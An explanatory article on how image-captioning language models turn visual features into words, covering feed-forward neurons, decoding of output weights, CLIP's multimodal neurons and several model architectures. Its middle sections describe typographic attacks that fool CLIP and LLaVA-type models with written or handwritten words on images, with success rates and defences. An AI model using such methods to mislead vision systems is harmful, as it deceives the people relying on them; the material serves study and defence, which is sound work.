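# Feed-forward neurons that turn visual features into words in image-captioning language models

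## How a picture becomes a caption inside a language model

An image-captioning language model is a neural network that takes a picture and describes it in words. Most open models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a format the language model accepts, and the language model, a transformer, generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* that the language model contains individual units, called neurons, that activate when the picture contains a particular thing and make related words more likely to appear in the caption. One of these neurons responded to horses, although the language model had been trained only on text.

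Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* that nobody can say why a given caption is misleading or biased without knowing how these models turn image features into words. Apart from this practical concern, researchers want to know whether the step from image to word happens in units small enough to identify individually.

### From pixels to the first noun

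The horse neuron comes from a captioning system that connects an image encoder to a language model through a projector. The system resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder, a network named BEIT, divides it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The projector, a single linear layer, maps each of these to a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the word vectors of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The 196 resulting vectors, called image tokens, go at the front of GPT-J's input, followed by the words "A picture of", so the model receives 199 vectors. It returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most probable one becomes the next word of the caption, and the process repeats. Schwettmann and colleagues concentrate on the first noun because it comes soonest after the picture and depends least on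 words the model has already produced.

Later models work in much the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises Qwen2.5-VL as placing patch vectors in the context like the embedding of any other token.

At each of the 199 positions the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer of the transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to that vector. For position i and layer ℓ:

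h_i(ℓ) = h_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

Here a is the attention output and m is the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each vocabulary item. This gives every item a score, called a logit. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The model predicts the next word using only the output at the final position, which in this prompt is "of". The horse is at an earlier position, perhaps patch 119. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so it cannot move information about the horse to "of". Only attention moves information between positions, by computing a weighted mixture of information from the current position and earlier ones. What the model computes at patch 119 therefore affects the next word only if attention in a later layer carries it to "of", either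 directly or through "A" or "picture".

A neuron active at an image token in the last layer cannot affect the next word, because no attention follows it. In earlier layers, a neuron can act at an image token, where later attention must carry its output to the final position, or at the final position itself, where it adds directly to the vector the model uses to predict the next word. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for neurons at the image tokens, and Pan and colleagues looked at the final position, so there is no strong reason to expect the two searches to find the same neurons.

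### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

The feed-forward layer expands the vector, applies a nonlinearity and projects it back down. Leaving out constant terms:

m = W_out · f(W_in · h)

In GPT-J, the matrix W_in maps the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream to 16,384 numbers. The function f is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. W_out then maps the result back to 4,096 numbers.

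A neuron is one of those 16,384 coordinates, taken after f. Researchers write it as layer and unit, so L14.u2019 is unit 2019 in layer 14. Each neuron has two fixed vectors. Its input weights determine which directions in the residual stream activate it, and its output weights are the vector it adds to the stream, scaled by the activation. If a_k is the activation of neuron k and v_k its output weights, the layer's whole output is a sum over neurons:

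m = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_n·v_n

This rearranges the same equation without approximation. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the input weights as a key that certain inputs match, and the output weights as the value that the layer retrieves in proportion to the match. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so on this view they are a very large store of associations.

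The evidence came from a 16-layer text model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every neuron's fragments, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. This was an early sign that one neuron may serve several concepts. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television programmes.

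The same study found that a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, which means hundreds at once. In at least roughly 68 percent of cases, the word that the layer's total output favoured most was not the top word of any individual neuron in it. A caption word may likewise come from the combined output of many neurons, with none standing out, so explanations based on single neurons call for caution.

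Researchers still use the key-value view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation and compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active directions. It concludes that the memories are nearly as interpretable.

The layer itself has changed more. The language models inside LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL use a gated design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced. It has three weight matrices where the older layer has two, and a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

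a = Swish(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h)

Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. In Shazeer's tests, the gated versions predicted held-out text slightly better, though he offered no explanation. Gating adds a third matrix, so he cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count constant. This is roughly why a LLaMA-type model of GPT-J's width has 11,008 neurons per layer, while GPT-J has 16,384.

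Gating matters for interpretation because it lets a neuron's activation be strongly negative. A GELU neuron's activation can hardly go below zero, so in effect the neuron either adds its output weights to the stream or adds almost nothing. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can also subtract its output weights, which happens when the gate term is large and positive and the other term is large and negative. They also compared input with output weights in 12 text models, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to add more of the direction they detect. In later layers, the tendency shifted towards removing it.

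### Turning output weights into words

A neuron's output weights are a list of several thousand numbers, which nobody can read directly. But they have the same length as the residual stream, so the word-scoring matrix can also turn them into a score for each vocabulary item. The highest-scoring items are the neuron's decoded tokens.

In a toy model, the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four words. At the final position the stream is h = (1, 0, 2). One neuron has input weights (2, 1, 0) and output weights v = (1, 0.5, −0.5). Its input is 2×1 + 1×0 + 0×2 = 2. With the simplest nonlinearity, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, its activation is also 2. The neuron adds 2v = (2, 1, −1) to the stream, which becomes (3, 1, 1).

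| Word | Word vector | Score of v alone | Logit before | Logit after, activation 2 | Logit after, activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| saddle | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| boat | (−1, 0, 2) | −2 | 3 | −1 | 7 |

The third column shows the decoding. This neuron's words are "horse" and "saddle". Before the neuron acts, the model would output "boat". The neuron raises the probability of "horse" from 20 percent to 88 percent. The last column shows the gated case, where an activation of −2 makes the same neuron suppress "horse".

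Each change in the table is the product of a score that depends only on the weights and an activation that depends only on the input. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived this split and named the factors the static score and the dynamic coefficient. They also tested whether decoding reveals more than the patterns people tend to find in any word list. Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens of real output weights and of random vectors with matching statistics. In GPT-2, they could tie 37 percent of the tokens to some concept for the real vectors, against 16 percent for the random ones. In a second model, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 percent. Decoding therefore recovers something real, but people also find themes in noise fairly often, so one suggestive list is weak evidence.

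For GPT-J's L14.u2019, the decoded tokens include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". They are computed from GPT-J's weights alone, without a picture. Those weights were learned from text, which may be why the list reads more like the vocabulary of an article about horses than a list of visible things. Another unit, L5.u4530, decodes to "herds", "livestock", "cattle", "herd" and "manure". Schwettmann and colleagues added the observation that L14.u2019 becomes active at image tokens where the picture shows a horse.

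Many neurons decode mostly to word fragments. For one randomly chosen photograph, the neuron with the highest score for contributing to the caption was L10.u927, whose top tokens are "onds", "rog", "lys", "arrow" and "ond". The researchers counted a neuron as "interpretable" only if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the high-scoring neurons met this standard. Results about "interpretable" neurons therefore leave out the other half, which matter just as much to the caption by the same score.

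Some neurons in other models do decode to readable lists of tokens. For a photograph of a snow-covered church, Pan and colleagues found neuron L31.u9192 in a version of LLaVA and neuron L29.u7331 in InstructBLIP. Both decode to the same five tokens: "church", "Church", "churches", and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen".

The toy example makes the method look better than it is in some ways. It leaves out the normalisation step that real models apply before scoring. It also has no later layers, which in a real model take in the neuron's output and may amplify or cancel it. It assumes that a vector from the middle of the network means the same thing as one at the end, which is least safe in early layers. When a neuron is active at an image token, the decoded words describe what it writes at that token, and attention may not pass that on.

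### The models and what each one's training allows

Researchers have studied such neurons mainly in a handful of open models. They differ in size, but the most important difference is whether training on pictures changed the language model's own weights.

| Model | Image tokens | Layers × neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Language model trained on images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiMBeR (BEIT and GPT-J) | 196 | 28 × 16,384 | 458,752 | No |
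| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 | Yes, in the second stage |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 32 | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | one per 28 × 28 pixels | 28 × 18,944 | 530,432 | Yes |

The horse neuron's setup, called LiMBeR, comes from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* by Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022). They froze an image encoder and GPT-J and trained only the linear layer between them, for 15,000 steps on about three million captioned images. They tried three encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language. CLIP had learned to match images with full captions, NF-ResNet to sort images into named classes, and BEIT to predict hidden parts of images without any exposure to language.

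The BEIT encoder was trained without text and GPT-J was trained without images, so if a GPT-J neuron links horse pictures with horse words, the link between its input and output weights existed before the model received any pictures. The projector can only have learned to map image vectors to inputs that activate GPT-J's existing neurons. Because it is linear, it has little capacity to translate images into words on its own. Schwettmann and colleagues compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke, which asked whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

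The setup has weaknesses that affect how the neurons can be interpreted. Merullo and colleagues found that BEIT conveys coarse visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, about as well as the other encoders, but is worse at conveying exact categories such as hippo or elephant. A neuron that looks vague in this model may therefore be getting vague input. They also warn of "runoff", in which GPT-J produces "the beach" and may then continue with "building a sandcastle" because of language patterns, even if the vector doesn't encode a sandcastle or the picture doesn't show one. Studying the first noun reduces this problem, but GPT-J could still guess that noun correctly after "A picture of".

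The original LLaVA joined a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, through one linear layer. According to *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), the first stage of training updated only that layer, using captions, and the second updated both the layer and the language model. LLaVA-1.5, described by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, kept the two stages but replaced the linear layer with a small two-layer network. It also used a CLIP encoder for larger images, which produces a 24-by-24 grid of 576 image tokens. *Imp* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5's second stage used 665,000 examples, each with an image, an instruction and a response.

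A neuron in LLaVA might therefore be a text neuron that image vectors also activate, or one that the second stage reshaped. To find out which, someone would have to examine the same neuron in Vicuna before the tuning, not just in the finished model. Some evidence suggests that captioning doesn't depend on this tuning. *Large Multimodal Models* mentions that training only the linear layer was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, although the training took longer, and Merullo and colleagues saw little benefit from also training the encoder or the language model. Neither result shows that individual neurons kept their roles. CLIP complicates the question further because its features have already been fitted to captions before the language model receives them.

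The name LLaVA also covers several models. Pan and colleagues used one built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, with 256 image tokens and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Unit numbers from that model don't apply to LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) diagrams the feed-forward layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B alongside InstructBLIP's.

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps the language model frozen, as LiMBeR does, so its feed-forward neurons were not trained on pictures either. Unlike LiMBeR, it connects the image encoder to the language model through the Q-Former, a transformer of 188 million parameters inherited from *BLIP-2* (2023), which condenses the encoder's output into 32 vectors. The Q-Former was trained on images paired with text, and in InstructBLIP it also takes in the user's instruction, so the image tokens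 can change with the question. A module of that size could do much of the translation into language-like form before the language model starts. The 32 tokens do not correspond to places in the picture, so Pan and colleagues had to leave InstructBLIP out when they mapped where in an image a neuron was active.

Qwen2.5-VL is the newest of the four models and the least like LiMBeR. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a two-layer network merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one image token. A 224-by-224 picture becomes 64 tokens, and a larger picture becomes more. The language model starts from the text model Qwen2.5, but after a first stage that trains the encoder, training updates every part together on about four trillion tokens of mixed images, text and video. After so much joint training, it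 makes little sense to describe a neuron as one that learned to process text and was then reused for pictures. Studying Qwen2.5-VL can show whether neurons that turn visual features into words exist in a model made for images, which studying LiMBeR cannot, but it reveals little about how those neurons arose.

All four models take in the image only at the input, but some newer designs also add image features at later layers. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) modifies LLaVA-1.5 so that features from several depths of the encoder enter the language model at every fourth layer. In such a model, a neuron in a middle layer may respond to image features that the earlier layers never processed.

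## What counts as a multimodal neuron: the CLIP findings and later meanings

Schwettmann and colleagues call GPT-J's horse neuron a "multimodal neuron". The term comes from earlier work on CLIP, where it meant a unit in an image encoder that activates for the same subject whether the picture contains the thing itself, a drawing of it or its written name. That definition doesn't involve producing words. A third definition, from 2025, is based on how active a neuron is on image tokens and on text tokens. A neuron can meet one of these definitions and fail the others, so the claim that a model contains multimodal neurons means little unless the definition is given.

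### The Spider-Man neuron

The idea started in neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from single cells in the brains of epilepsy patients. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes one cell in the hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. A photograph and a written name share almost no visual features, so the cell seemed to respond to the person and not to any particular shape.

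Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar units in CLIP. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(I, t) = (M_image(I) · M_text(t)) / (‖M_image(I)‖ × ‖M_text(t)‖)

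This lets CLIP classify images without further training. The user encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence encoding is closest to the image's encoding.

The best-known example is neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50-x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That detector responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

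"Text" here means writing that appears in the picture as pixels. Neuron 244 is in the image encoder, which never receives typed words. Goh and colleagues set aside the match between the image and text encoders, since CLIP is trained to produce it, and focused on the more surprising finding that the image encoder had learned to read written words.

A captioning model can receive "horse" as a photograph of the animal, a photograph of the written word, or a typed token. The CLIP study compared the first two, which both enter the network as images. Showing that a neuron responds to both a photograph and the typed token takes a separate experiment.

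### What else the image encoder contained

Goh and colleagues mainly used two methods. They searched a large set of images for those that activate a neuron most, and they used feature visualisation, which creates an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. They also drew English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most.

Feature visualisation works badly when a neuron responds to several kinds of image, because the result tends to jumble them together or show only one. The researchers therefore added a way of steering it. Let g(x) be the activations of the lower layers for image x, and let f compute the neuron's activation from them. They collected images on a theme, such as faces, and trained a linear classifier with weights w to tell them from ordinary images using the lower-layer activations. They then searched for the image that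 maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The first term is the neuron's activation. The second term favours lower-layer activity that both fits the theme and raises that activation. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the theme is faces, emotion neurons produce faces with matching expressions.

Both methods focus on what activates a neuron most strongly, which may be unrepresentative. Goh and colleagues therefore also sampled images across the whole range of activation for a few neurons and labelled them without seeing the activations. They labelled about 650 images for a Donald Trump neuron. More than 90 percent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. For an East Africa neuron, the strongest activations came from flags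 and country names, but the medium ones, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity.

The researchers also classified 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 percent interpretable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 88 percent. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6 percent. The concepts covered by the interpretable neurons included places, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands, colours and numbers of objects. The researchers estimated that about 4 percent of neurons in RN50-x4 represented geographic regions. Some associations were offensive. OpenAI describes a "Middle East" neuron linked with terrorism and another neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

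These are still judgements from a small sample by the people who found the neurons. Goh and colleagues were also wary of the term "concept neuron" because they thought it would lead people to read too much into the findings. They preferred to compare such a neuron to a topic, since it also responds, though more weakly, to associated things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning also fires for images of breakfast.

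CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises. It represents them with combinations of neurons, as it does many emotions. "Jealous", for example, is roughly success plus grumpiness. OpenAI also could not find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP often recognised photographs taken there and sometimes even the neighbourhood. So the model may still encode a concept that lacks its own neuron, either as a direction or in some more complicated way.

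### Fooling CLIP with handwriting

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on something else might fool the classifier. Neuron 1330, for example, responds to piggy banks and also to strings of dollar signs. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI put dollar signs over a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. They called this a typographic attack, and it also worked with handwritten labels on real objects.

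To measure how often the attack works, they overlaid a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The added text changed about 7 to 8.5 percent of the pixels. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. Before the attack, the classifier was right on 74.2 percent of the images.

| Writing on the image | Target class | How the researchers chose it | Success rate |
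|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The "meow" result is good evidence that inspecting neurons can reveal something useful about a model's behaviour, because nobody would have found the word by searching the list of ImageNet classes. It is weaker evidence about any individual neuron, because writing on a picture changes many activations at once, so a successful attack can't show how much of the error passes through neuron 1330.

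Later studies of CLIP models with transformer image encoders suggest that information about written words comes mainly from attention layers. These encoders have an extra position, the class token, whose final vector becomes the embedding. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained simple classifiers on the class token at each layer to predict which word was written on the image. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network. Attention layers added this information, while feed-forward layers tended to reduce it. The researchers then switched off a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this raised accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22.06 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1 point.

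Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also found that reading and object recognition depend largely on different attention heads. Across five CLIP models, turning the reading heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9 percent and reduced it by up to 1 percent on ordinary images. In transformer versions of CLIP, then, the attack depends heavily on which information attention carries to the class token. Goh and colleagues described neurons in a different architecture, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it is evidence against explaining typographic attacks by multimodal neurons alone.

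The weakness carries over to models that write text. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stood beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. Accuracy fell from 99.22 to 33.85 percent for the encoder used in the LLaVA models they tested. The LLaVA-1.6 models, which attach a language model to this encoder, fell from 97.50 to 58.43 percent with 7 billion parameters and from 98.97 to 84.85 percent with 34 billion. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. Larger language models generally did better, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost more than the 4-billion one. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines these attacks in household robots.

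Hufe and colleagues note that their defence may not help models such as LLaVA, because it protects only the class token, and LLaVA also uses patch vectors, which can still encode the written word. This is a possible confound for research on caption neurons. If a LLaVA neuron is active on a picture of a stable with "HORSES" painted over the door, the activation may come from the encoder recognising the written word. This problem is less likely with LiMBeR's BEIT encoder, since BEIT was never trained on captions.

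### Why CLIP's neurons do not write captions

CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding. It has no vocabulary and does not predict a next word, so the closest its neurons come to promoting a word is raising the similarity between an image and a text that someone has supplied.

Goh and colleagues did examine this connection. If one ignores where things are in the picture, the similarity score has approximately this form:

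score = (x_imgᵀ · W · x_text) / (‖x_img‖ × ‖x_text‖)

Here x_img lists the activations of the neurons in the penultimate layer, x_text is the text embedding, and W is a fixed matrix. Each neuron has its own row of W, which determines which texts score higher when the neuron is active, much as a GPT-J neuron's output weights determine its decoded tokens. The researchers searched for the texts that best matched particular neurons. For a "shocked" neuron, one result began with "omg!", and for a "happy" neuron, several contained "smile". When they raised the activation of individual emotion neurons while the encoder processed a blank image, the score for the corresponding emotion word went up.

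Some CLIP neurons causally affect the score CLIP gives to a match between a picture and a word. But the user supplies the word, and CLIP can score any text. A captioning model has to choose a word from tens of thousands, given only the picture and a short prompt. Finding a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP therefore doesn't explain how a language model gets from an image embedding to the word "Spider-Man".

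RN50-x4 also has a different architecture. It is a ResNet, a network built from convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every place in an image. A neuron in its last convolutional layer is one such filter's output, with a separate activation at each place. The network has no transformer feed-forward layer and no residual stream in the usual sense. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, explain that each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input but then applies a nonlinearity to the sum. The contributions of earlier layers therefore don't simply add up in the final result, so reading a neuron's output weights as an addition to a running total fails for most of the network.

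### Following a neuron's effect through attention

Versions of CLIP with a transformer image encoder have feed-forward neurons of the kind found in GPT-J. These models don't write captions, but their output can be compared with text, so researchers can study what each neuron contributes to it. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) developed a way to determine this contribution for ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers.

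A neuron's direct effect, which is what it adds to the class token and hence to the embedding, is small. Only attention moves information between positions, so a neuron active at an image patch cannot affect the class token directly. Neurons active at the class token can, but what they add hardly varies between images. The same three researchers had shown this in an earlier study, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). They replaced the direct contributions of all feed-forward layers with their averages over many images (mean-ablation). Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 70.22 to 67.04 percent in ViT-B-16, from 75.25 to 74.12 in ViT-L-14 and from 77.95 to 76.30 in ViT-H-14. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

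Another approach is to replace a neuron's activation with its average and measure the total effect on the embedding, both direct and through later layers. A neuron that normally contributes a lot may appear to do very little in this test, because many neurons encode the same concept and later parts of the network can compensate when one of them stops working.

Gandelsman and colleagues chose a middle course and followed the neuron's output through later attention heads and from there straight to the embedding. They call this the second-order effect:

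φ(I) = Σ_ℓ′ Σ_h Σ_i [ p_i × a_i(ℓ′,h) ] · [ P · W(ℓ′,h) · w ]

In this formula, p_i is the neuron's activation at position i in image I, and a_i(ℓ′,h) is the class token's attention weight on that position in head h of a later layer ℓ′. The vector w holds the neuron's output weights, W(ℓ′,h) is the matrix that the head applies to its input, and P maps the result into the embedding space. The first bracket depends on the image, but the second depends only on the model's weights, so it can be computed once for each head.

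Suppose a neuron has activation 4 at a patch showing a horse's head and 0 everywhere else. If a later attention head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, it adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times the neuron's fixed vector for that attention head to the embedding. An attention head that gives the patch a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.04 times the neuron's vector for that attention head. The neuron's second-order effect is the sum of these contributions over all later attention heads.

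The researchers estimated average effects from about 5,000 ImageNet images and tested what happened to accuracy when they removed the variation around those averages. Neurons in layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Each individual neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images. For layer 9 they compared the second-order effect with the total effect of changing the activations, which they call the indirect effect:

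| Effect averaged out in layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Averaging out the neurons' second-order effect does more damage than changing their activations outright, because later layers can compensate for a changed activation, while averaging out the second-order effect alters only the final sum. The 29.6 percent therefore reflects how much these neurons contribute in normal operation, and the 52.3 percent reflects how well the network performs without their usual activity. Neither number is the layer's "true" importance. In the larger ViT-L-14, the largest drop from averaging out second-order effects was relatively smaller, and the damage was spread over more layers.

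The last column of the table matters for putting neurons into words. For each neuron, a single direction in the embedding space captures much of the second-order effect, and replacing the full effect with that one direction hardly changed accuracy. Because CLIP puts pictures and texts in the same space, the direction can then be approximated by a weighted sum of text embeddings:

r ≈ γ_1·M_text(t_1) + … + γ_m·M_text(t_m)

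A search algorithm picks the texts from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words. The weights γ may be negative. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For neuron 2914, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects showed both cars and boats.

Four words only partly describe a neuron, however. Gandelsman and colleagues tried between 4 and 128 texts per neuron and came close to the original accuracy only with 128. The algorithm also returns words for any direction, so the labels need independent support, and the matching images provide some.

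An attack on CLIP provides more evidence that its neurons mix unrelated concepts. If they do, adding one of a neuron's concepts to a picture should push CLIP towards another. For pairs of classes, the researchers selected neurons that favoured the wrong class, collected words from their descriptions, and had a language model combine those words with the correct object in a sentence. An image generator then produced a picture from the sentence. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For ships mistaken for trucks, the figures were 5.7 and 0. These success rates are modest, and for birds mistaken for frogs, the advantage over choosing words similar to the wrong class (8.0 against 5.0) was within the variation between runs. Still, the results suggest that the mixture of meanings affects CLIP's behaviour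 and isn't just an accident of how people label neurons.

One direction is not always enough to describe a neuron. When Bu and Gandelsman applied a related analysis to the last layer of a ResNet CLIP, reducing each neuron to one direction lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 66.9 percent. Accuracy stayed at 70.7 percent when they instead used one direction for each combination of a neuron and an attention head in the final pooling layer. Neuron 624, for example, responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Many neuron-head combinations are still polysemantic.

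A neuron's contribution therefore depends partly on the attention heads that pass on its output, in captioning models as well. Directly decoding a neuron's output weights leaves out the matrices that later heads apply, so the tokens L14.u2019 promotes when it is active on an image patch showing a horse may differ from its decoded tokens.

### Three definitions and three test cases

Goh and colleagues used "multimodal neuron" in the response sense, for a neuron that activates for the same concept shown as a picture or as text. The translation sense comes from Schwettmann and colleagues, who used the term for a language-model neuron that activates on image content and promotes related words in the output. Papers still mention both kinds together. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes the GPT-J neurons as "similar"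 to CLIP's, although it characterises CLIP's by what activates them and GPT-J's by the text concepts they promote.

The third usage, the activation-statistics sense, comes from *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers classified a LLaVA-1.5 neuron as multi-modal if, in the samples that activated it most, it tended to respond strongly to both image tokens and text tokens. The rule doesn't require the images and text to be about the same thing, although the researchers observed that they usually were.

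| Sense | What the neuron must do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Activate for one concept both as a picture and as text | Activations for pictures of the concept, for text about it, and for other concepts in both forms |
| Translation | Activate on image content and promote related words | Activations for images with and without the content, the words it favours, and the change in the caption when someone alters the neuron |
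| Activation-statistics | Be strongly active on image tokens and on text tokens | Counts of active tokens over a large set of images with text |

The first example is a neuron in a captioning model that is active on pictures of horses but promotes no word. It fails the translation test. Whether it passes either of the other tests depends on what it does when the model receives text, which can't be inferred from its response to pictures. It may still be useful to the model, for instance by activating later neurons that promote "horse". For the same reason, finding that its decoded tokens are meaningless fragments isn't enough to show that it promotes no word. Showing that requires changing its activation and checking the caption.

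A neuron that promotes "horse" whatever the input is more misleading. It carries no information about the picture and makes "horse" a little more likely even for a photograph of a boat. It is therefore not multi-modal in the response sense or the translation sense. But its decoded tokens look perfect, and removing it while the model describes a photograph of a horse lowers the probability of "horse", which looks like causal evidence. If its constant activation is high enough, it also counts as multi-modal in the activation-statistics sense. Only a comparison with pictures that contain no horses would reveal that it promotes "horse" regardless of the input.

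A neuron that is active on horse pictures and promotes "horse" is a good candidate for the translation sense, but researchers would still need to show that its activity on the picture makes the word more likely in the caption. It may not qualify in the response sense, since it might stay inactive when the model reads the typed word "horse". L14.u2019 must have been active on some text during training, because GPT-J learned its weights only from text, but we can't tell which text from the words it promotes.

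## Where in the model image features become readable as words

A neuron can translate image content into words only if the content reaches it in some other form. The projector might already map an image patch of a horse to something close to the language model's input vector for "horse", so that the language model only has to arrange words into a sentence. Or the projector might pass on vectors unlike any word, which the language model's layers have to interpret. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this and concluded that the translation happens inside the language model. Later studies, which read image tokens in other ways, have found word-like content much earlier in the model.

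### The nearest-word test

Schwettmann and colleagues ran 1,000 random photographs from COCO, a collection with human-written captions and object labels, through BEIT and the linear projector. They mapped the resulting image tokens to the five nearest items in GPT-J's vocabulary, and did the same with 1,000 random vectors. They then scored the words with CLIPScore, a rescaled version of the similarity that CLIP computes between a picture and a text, and BERTScore, which compares a text with the human captions using vectors from a language model.

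| Text scored against the image | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.3286 |
| Words nearest to image tokens | 19.17 | 0.3291 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.5251 |
| Five nouns from human annotations | 27.89 | 0.4470 |

The words nearest to the image tokens matched the pictures no better than the words nearest to random vectors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave D = 0.037 for the two sets of CLIPScores (p > 0.5). The gap between the scores for the image tokens' words and those for the annotators' nouns was above 0.9, so CLIPScore can distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones.

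For this model, the result rules out the simplest form of translation by the projector, in which an image patch showing a horse becomes roughly the input vector for "horse". Concluding that the translation happens inside the language model also requires assuming that an image token with any word-like meaning would be near the input vector of a related word, and that assumption can be false.

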